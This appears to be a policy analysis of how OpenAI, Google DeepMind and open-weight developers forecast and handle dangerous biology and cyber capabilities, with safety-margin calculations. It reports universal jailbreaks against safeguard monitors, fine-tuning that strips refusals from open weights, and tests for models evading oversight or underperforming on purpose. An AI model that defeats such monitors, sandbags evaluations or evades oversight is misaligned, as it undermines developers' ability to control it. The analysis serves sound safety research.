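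Most of the safeguards were ready at release. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model judged whether each answer was safe to show. Together they covered all of the agent's traffic. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all, though the institute had not yet tested the updated system. OpenAI was still building the programme it had promised in June, which would give vetted biologists fuller answers. It described its protections for the model's weights too generally for outsiders to tell whether those protections met the High standard.

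Heidecke had told Axios in June that even 99% accuracy would not be sufficient and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". On a set of difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the content it should have caught. That figure understates the whole system's performance, since OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty and an attacker would also have to get past the other layers, but it is still far below the standard Heidecke had set in public.

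In August OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology for the same precautionary reason, and it continued to do so with later GPT-5 models.

### The cyber forecast

OpenAI again published its forecast first in a system card. On 18 November 2025 it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that it rated below High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says the company expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

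The public warning followed three weeks later in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). This time OpenAI gave figures from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels".

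This planning rule is the most useful part of the post. A developer that follows it does not have to guess which model will cross the threshold, and it starts work on its safeguards right away. Staff must prepare every release as if it were dangerous, but this is manageable if most of the work carries over from one model to the next.

Much of the gain between the two scores came from compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to ten windows. Irregular, an outside security company that could not make full use of compaction in the time it had, found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. OpenAI left this finding out of its December post. Attackers can also use compaction, so the rise in risk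 was real, but it may have come more from the model's ability to work for longer than from greater hacking skill.

OpenAI's December post also described High differently from its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The post applied the term to models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion requires less capability than automating one, but a well-defended system may be a harder target than a reasonably hardened one. Anyone checking the forecast later would first have to decide which definition to use.

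### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High, and OpenAI repeated the forecast. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more careful, saying that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

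The trigger was a set of "canary" thresholds, the scores a model must reach on three tests before OpenAI considers that it might be High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
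| Cyber Range | Completing whole attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model and GPT-5.2-Codex differed by only about three attempts out of 102, so the main evidence for treating them differently comes from the Cyber Range. The new model completed some Cyber Range scenarios that its predecessors had failed, including one that required coordinating an attack over an unreliable connection, but the simulated networks had no active defenders. In Irregular's tests, the model solved none of the long, realistic scenarios and did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 on two of three groups of shorter challenges. The phrase "cannot rule out" therefore describes the evidence more accurately than Altman's word "hits".

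OpenAI had adapted the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent and could send risky requests to a less capable model. It also opened Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme for defenders that it had promised in December. Anyone who logged in could use the advanced abilities by default, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. These safeguards were looser than those for biology, partly because defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers.

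After 57 days, the monitor was still unfinished and less ready than its biological counterpart had been. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat it and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that these did not justify a delay and promised to fix them. In about ten hours, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote a single message that got prohibited answers to 78% of a set of requests, with up to 200 tries per request. On difficult examples, only about a quarter of the answers the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories, which left reviewers with many false alarms. OpenAI relied on its other safeguards, such as tracking and banning accounts. That may be reasonable for cyber campaigns, which take many steps and give the company several chances to notice them.

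A second gap concerned internal use. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI needed safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. On the day of the release, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. The framework partly supports that reading, because it mentions the combination in its description of the risk, though not in the requirement itself. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It also considered its internal monitoring inadequate for a formal safety case, because the monitoring checked activity only afterwards. OpenAI had known since November that the rule would probably soon apply, and could have clarified it then,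 before the answer affected a particular model.

### How much time the warnings gave

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast in a system card | 25 February 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Public post | 18 June 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| First model treated as High | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 |
| Days from system card to model | 142 | 79 |
| Days from post to model | 29 | 57 |
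| Unfinished at release | Access programme for vetted biologists | Fixes for known jailbreaks; safeguards for internal use |

OpenAI had more time to prepare than these intervals suggest, but outsiders had only the notice it gave them. By July 2025, OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and it said its cyber safeguards had taken months of work.

### The case for early disclosure

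A warning lets other people prepare for a danger that the developer cannot remove alone. In the June post, OpenAI called for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of new pathogens and stronger protection of infrastructure. These measures would help against a weapon made with any company's model, including a less careful company's. OpenAI also announced a July biodefence summit for government researchers and nonprofits. In December, it offered free security scanning to some open-source software projects and planned a council of experienced cyber defenders to advise it.

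Twenty-nine days is enough to hold a meeting but far too short to change how an industry screens DNA orders. The cyber warning was more likely to be useful, since a company can install overdue software updates within 57 days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, called the warning a reason to get "the security foundations right". Defenders should have been doing that anyway, but a credible deadline can lead them to prioritize neglected work.

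Disclosure also lets outsiders hold the company to what it said. Within two months of each forecast, OpenAI was treating a model as High. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were right, because OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides the rating, and it never established that either model had the predicted ability. Its promises about safeguards are easier to check. In June it said it would not release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. That public promise would have made it awkward to release ChatGPT agent with only o3's protections.

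After the July release, Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating the model High without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and holding the summit. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it would catch someone misusing the model. OpenAI could answer these questions only with evidence from actual use, so a company that discloses early needs to report again later.

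### The case against

A warning could advertise the capability to people who want to misuse it. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in July that the idea that models offer only what a search engine could find was "definitely not true today", which might encourage a would-be attacker. Press coverage can also remove the qualifications. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Barak saying he could not "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but its headline stated the ability as fact. Semafor ran a similar headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

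The June and December posts probably added little danger. OpenAI left out technical details and did not explain how to get past its safeguards. It also published before releasing the models it warned about, so an attacker could not act on the news until the new protections were in place. The posts may have led some people to try other companies' models, but they could have learned as much from published test scores.

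A company also benefits from saying that its next product will be powerful. OpenAI used the June post to say that biosecurity start-ups would "pencil out for investors", and the December post to promote Aardvark, its own security tool. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told Axios that the growing power of models showed why the worldwide build-out of AI infrastructure should be "really U.S.-led". These messages are commercial and political, so readers should discount their tone, but the forecast could still be right. OpenAI also made its products less useful or convenient for some customers when it blocked some legitimate biology and required identity checks for cyber users. Readers can best protect themselves by looking for claims that could be proved wrong.

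Vagueness is the more serious fault. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) said the December warning should surprise "exactly no one". A health ministry could not tell from the biology post whether it had a month or two years. Officials also could not easily turn the word "High" into an estimate of danger because, as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes, specialists disagree about how seriously to take biological threats, especially from people acting alone.

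OpenAI could have been more specific without helping attackers. It could have published a range of likely dates with a probability, and the test scores that would lead it to treat a model as High, alongside the latest scores. It could have kept to the framework's definition and named the two or three measures it most wanted governments or companies to take first. OpenAI could share more sensitive findings privately with the American and British government institutes that already test its models. For biology, it could have issued a prominent warning with dates and scores in February 2025, which would have given outsiders nearly five months' notice instead of one. Its August 2026 warning about Astra at least described a model it had already built.

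## Google DeepMind's early warning tests: how large a safety margin is needed

Google DeepMind tries to define in advance when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold, whereas OpenAI relied on its staff's judgment when it issued its 2025 warnings. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold, a test result which signals that a model may soon reach the dangerous level. The safety margin is the distance between the two thresholds. If the margin is too small, a model can become dangerous before its safeguards are ready, but if it is too large, every new model sets off the alert and the alert carries little information.

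### How the alerts work

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024, uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The company defines each CCL by tracing the main paths through which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities the model would need. The CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

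Google DeepMind runs its "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. When it later retrains the model, it runs a lighter check to see whether the model's abilities have changed enough to need the full set again. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, consult outside experts "as needed" and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may only move the alert threshold.

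The company can also test more often, or move an alert, when progress is fast enough to make the margin inadequate. The framework doesn't specify the size of the margin, and its glossary places alerts only "marginally earlier than our CCLs". The framework also lets Google DeepMind choose specific safeguards after a model has reached a CCL, on the ground that it isn't always possible to foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. It is reasonable to leave the details until then, but the margin helps only if work that takes a long time starts when the alert goes off.

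Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are easy to confuse with alerts. An alert is a sign that a model is near a dangerous ability, whereas a TCL is itself a dangerous ability that could lead to "significant" rather than "severe" harm and triggers a proportionately lighter review. Google DeepMind set one TCL for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about where it is running. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at the research organisation GovAI welcomed this earlier layer but pointed out that the company had not explained how significant harm differs from severe harm.

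The stealth level is also not entirely new, because its definition nearly matches that of a level Google DeepMind had until then classed as an exploratory CCL. The company ranked the new version below a CCL but added a process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which the exploratory version lacked.

### The biology alert: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) when it released the model on 1 August 2025. Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the jump was so large, Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests and found that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

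Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark the company reported. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed, but they did not consistently get a user through all the hardest steps. The judgment rested mainly on the model's general capabilities and on estimates from eight internal and seven external experts, who played through attack scenarios to assess how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors would hamper the kind of attacker the threshold describes, who has few resources.

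The alert was supposed to go off before the CCL came into question. But when Deep Think triggered it, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had already reached the CCL, so the margin gave no lead time. The company was still able to launch because it had safeguards to switch on. It blocked dangerous answers, limited how fast people could use the model, ran slower monitoring with human review, and suspended abusive accounts. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Security for the weights already met the standard that the CCL required. Google DeepMind activated the safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier.

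Google DeepMind resolved the question faster than Anthropic did. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, stated that later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report gave this conclusion in a single sentence, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

By then the company had also changed its definitions. When it published version 3.0 of the framework in September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" them to pick out the most critical threats. A model used to reach the CBRN level if it could significantly assist a low-resourced person with scientific protocols and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new level requires that the help add expected harm at a severe scale. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert, although it did better than Deep Think on several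 sets of laboratory questions and no worse on virology troubleshooting.

Decent reasons support the change. A test of knowledge alone may overstate real danger, and the outside red team found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people time but did little for others and sometimes hindered them. Google DeepMind also kept its safeguards on. Still, a developer that changes its alert rule seven weeks after a model reaches an alert should publish the old model's score under the new rule and the new model's score under the old one. Without both scores, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has improved its measurement or relaxed its standard.

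### The cyber alerts: Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattack, and Deep Think reached it too. Google DeepMind responded by adding safeguards and testing more often. To reach the critical capability level (CCL) at that time, a model had to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more.

The main evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, the hardest twelve of which were at the level of an experienced professional. In its November report, Google DeepMind said the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the twelve and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. A model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This scoring suits the purpose because an attacker can also keep trying.

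A score of eleven out of twelve leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned thirteen harder challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, so the company concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also between the two thresholds in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

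So the cyber alert gave much more notice than the biology one. At least eight months passed between the first model to reach the alert threshold and the last of these models, which Google DeepMind still placed below the CCL. The company used that time to build better tests, which a developer can hardly do once a model has reached the CCL.

### Gemini 4 and the limits of what outsiders can see

Google was more cautious with its next generation. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 the company withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Selected cyber defenders got it first, through the Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

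Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed the framework's new structure and assessed the model separately against CCLs and TCLs. The company also examined whether the model might recognise biology tests and deliberately underperform on them. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts of the process were becoming automated.

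Fifteen days after that post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced an even stronger model, and cyber defenders again got it first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had entries dated up to 5 November but none for Carbon. The framework lets the company skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if an internal body judges the risk acceptable. That may be sensible, but outsiders would most like to see the results for models given to professional hackers, even well-intentioned ones.

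Google had been criticized before for publishing safety information late. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) found none two weeks later. A governance expert criticized the six-page model card that followed for its "meager" information (Fortune, 2025). In August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, so the public had no safety report in the weeks when an early warning would have been most useful.

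Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on CBRN tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. Later reports on Gemini were more detailed. As the GovAI reviewer noted, the framework still leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also doesn't require Google DeepMind to disclose an alert. The company aims to inform governments only if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which is too late for an early warning.

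### How large the margin must be

A simple calculation gives the minimum safety margin. Suppose a test score rises by *g* a month, tests are *d* months apart, safeguards need *L* months, and a test may understate a model's ability by up to *e*. *T* is the capability threshold and *A* is the alert threshold, both on the test's scale.

The worst case starts with a model that scores just below *A*. Its true ability may already be *A* + *e*. Nobody runs the test again for *d* months, and in that time ability rises by *gd*. The next test sets off the alert and staff begin work on the safeguards, which takes *L* months, while ability rises by another *gL*. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the total must not exceed *T*:

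*A* + *e* + *g*(*d* + *L*) ≤ *T*

The margin, *T* − *A*, must therefore be at least *g*(*d* + *L*) + *e*.

OpenAI's cyber scores, for example, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. Percentages cannot go above 100, so a model's progress appears to slow near the top even if it is improving steadily. Log-odds avoid this because they grow without limit as the score nears 100%. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%. A score of 27% is therefore −0.99 and 76% is 1.15, a rise of 2.15 in three months, or about 0.72 a month.

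Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds. With tests every three months, a lead time of two months and no test error, the margin is 0.72 × (3 + 2), or about 3.6. The alert must therefore be set at −1.4, a score of about 20%. GPT-5, at 27%, would already have set it off in August. Other assumptions give very different alert levels.

| Months between tests | Lead time in months | Test error in log-odds | Highest safe alert |
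|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 51% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.4% |

None of these alerts is "marginally" below 90%. Frequent testing helps but cannot make up for slow safeguards. With a six-month lead time, even a developer that tested continuously would need to set its alert at about 11%. A developer that finishes its safeguards in advance reduces *L* to nearly zero and can set its alert much higher. That is why little damage resulted when the alert for Deep Think came too late.

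An alert set at 1.4% is close to useless because almost any capable model would exceed it. A developer might as well drop it and prepare for every new model as if it could cross the capability threshold, as OpenAI decided to do for cybersecurity in December 2025.

### Where the calculation fails

The rate of progress is the least certain estimate. The 0.72 per month comes from only two models, and part of the gain came from a technique that let the second model work for longer. If the true rate were twice as high, the alert level in the main example would fall from 20% to below 1%. On Google's twelve hard challenges, the score rose from six to eleven, an increase of 2.4 in log-odds. If the earlier score belongs to Deep Think, the increase took about three and a half months, which gives a rate of 0.67 per month. The agreement with OpenAI's 0.72 is encouraging but may be luck, because solving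 one more or one fewer challenge would change the rate considerably.

Small tests also make *e* large. If the twelve challenges are a random sample of the skills that matter, two standard errors at a score of 50% are about 1.15 in log-odds. Using that value in the main example lowers the alert to about 7%. This is less than one challenge in twelve, so the test is too short to support the margin it needs.

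Progress may also be sudden. An attack that takes 20 steps succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 67% of the time. Because a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the completion rate, a test that counts only complete attacks will show little until shortly before the model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind's result of zero out of thirteen has this weakness. It supports the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, but does not show how far below. Scores for the separate stages of each attack would be a better basis for an alert.

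The opposite problem is saturation, where a model solves nearly every task on a test and its successors can improve a great deal without scoring higher. Anthropic later had this problem with its Mythos models. A developer needs a harder test before models saturate the old one, and it needs to run both on the same models for a while. Otherwise, it won't know how fast models are improving on the new test.

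Even a perfectly measured score does not establish how close a model is to being dangerous. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 90% on a set of hacking exercises, and the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity did about as well on those exercises as its predecessor. The link between scores and danger is even weaker in biology, where Google DeepMind relied heavily on expert opinion to declare the alert for Deep Think. Expert opinion has no monthly growth rate to use in the formula. The formula is most useful for identifying margins that are clearly too small, and it cannot show that a margin is safe.

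### When to test

The interval *d* is the only term that a developer controls directly, and the early policies defined it as a set increase in effective compute. This is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better methods, so doubling efficiency counts as much as doubling computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's trial framework of the same year called for tests after every twofold increase. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, or every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

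Converting these steps into months requires a growth rate. If effective compute rises tenfold in a year, a twofold increase takes 3.6 months, a fourfold increase 7.2 and a sixfold increase 9.3. In the main example, with a two-month lead time, Anthropic's step alone would have required an alert near 1%. The calendar rule therefore mostly determined the timing whenever effective compute grew less than about sixteenfold a year, the rate at which a fourfold step takes six months. It would still have triggered first at any rate below 256-fold.

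Measuring in compute still has the advantage of tying tests to the cause of progress, so a company that suddenly trains a far larger model has to test during the run instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. But developers can raise a model's abilities without much more training. Deep Think reached the biology alert within an existing model family, partly by reasoning for longer, and a rule that counted only training compute could have missed it. Google DeepMind caught it with a more flexible rule, which calls for the full tests after an exceptional rise in general ability.

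Anthropic later loosened its calendar rule to six months' worth of improvements, and version 3.1 of Google's framework has no fixed interval. Flexibility avoids pointless tests on minor updates, but it also lets a busy company decide that a change was too small to matter. It is safer to use all three triggers: a jump in compute, a jump in general ability, and a maximum number of months between tests. That maximum should depend on the safety margin. If the alert is at 20% in the example above, the company must test again before the fourth month ends.

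### Forecasting the rate of progress

A forecast can replace the assumption that *g* will stay the same. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would do on tests. It checked them on past results for 38 models. The chosen method predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then uses that to predict its score on a particular test. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on a software engineering benchmark by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat high but close enough to plan by. The paper also applied the method to a cybersecurity benchmark, so developers could consider using it to set alerts.

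Experts have done much worse at forecasting AI capabilities in biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and people with strong forecasting records when a model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025.

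The two results suggest estimating *g* from trends in test scores and using a value from the fast end of the range, because a late alert does more harm than an early one. A company that had relied on the virology forecast would have started work on its safeguards several years after it needed them. The EU's code of practice asks developers to "apply safety margins" for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail, but the formula above covers only uncertainty. A developer that expects its first classifier to need repairs should also add the repair time to *L*.

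## Models with downloadable weights: deciding before a release that cannot be undone

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think without knowing whether the model had reached the company's biology threshold. This was fairly safe because the model ran on computers the company controlled, where staff could block answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if later tests went badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options, because anyone can download the model, run it in private, change it and pass on copies.

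Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer controls access. Refusal training travels with the weights, but users can reverse it by fine-tuning (further training on examples they choose). Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer.

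Precautionary activation is not available for models with open weights, because if developers found six months after release that a model had crossed a threshold, they could not change the copies already in use.

An open-weight developer also needs a wider safety margin. It can't act on new test results after publishing the weights, so the margin must cover every improvement anyone will make to the model for as long as copies exist. Nobody can calculate how wide that margin should be, but the developer can test how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model today.

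### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. He said it needed more safety tests and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated the danger of an open model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. Developers had usually checked how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, but an attacker would remove that protection first. The researchers assumed the attacker was a group with technical skill, its own specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning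 methods, which reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

Training the model to comply cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its other abilities. For biology, the researchers added specialist questions and practice in searching the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and in biology also with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

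In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

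The cyber result is convincing. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and more hacking practice did not fix those faults. The biology result depends on o3 having been safely below High. That was doubtful, because nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it was only slightly stronger than o3. Nobody could monitor gpt-oss after its release, so OpenAI had reason to require a larger margin below High, but the published comparison does not show one.

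Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's full potential. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers will also have better methods in later years, so the study estimates the worst case as of August 2025, not for the lifetime of the weights.

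OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI made this comparison only for biology, and gpt-oss may have added more in cybersecurity. NIST, a US government agency, later found that gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 35.5%. Those figures omit the other two open models in OpenAI's comparison, so the true increase may have been smaller.

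### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model worse at hacking before publishing the weights. It made the model available through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's existing Kimi K3 with much more training.

During that training, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software and gave each model three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking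 skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without Moonshot's filtering, the new training would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score. The filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Even in log-odds, it removed only 0.8 of a gain of 2.9. Google's and OpenAI's models improved by roughly 0.7 log-odds a month on their hacking tests in 2025. If that rate applied to K3, the filtering set it back by about five weeks.

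Filtering may have done so little because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has most of the skills needed to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security. The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with suitable data could train it further on security tasks, and only a test like OpenAI's would show how quickly they could recover the lost points.

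According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) supports this claim. It found K3.1 Pro about equal, on three simulated networks, to a model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach that level, so its release put a new level of hacking ability within everyone's reach even though Moonshot kept to its rule.

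The rule is weak because it compares a model with its competitors and, unlike a capability threshold, sets no level of danger at which Moonshot would stop. Each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, Moonshot may publish a stronger one too, so the rule limits only how fast the capabilities of its published models increase.

AISI published its findings after the weights were out, but outside testing can happen earlier. American and British officials released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. They had time for only one benchmark of 41 tasks, so their estimate was less certain than those for other models. A developer could first offer a model through its own service, give outside testers more than the twelve days Moonshot left before the weights were due,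 and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

*Deep Ignorance* reports more encouraging results for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents related to dangerous biology before training began. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

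The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models did, and performed as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what models with protections added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models, and a well-funded attacker could fine-tune on much more.

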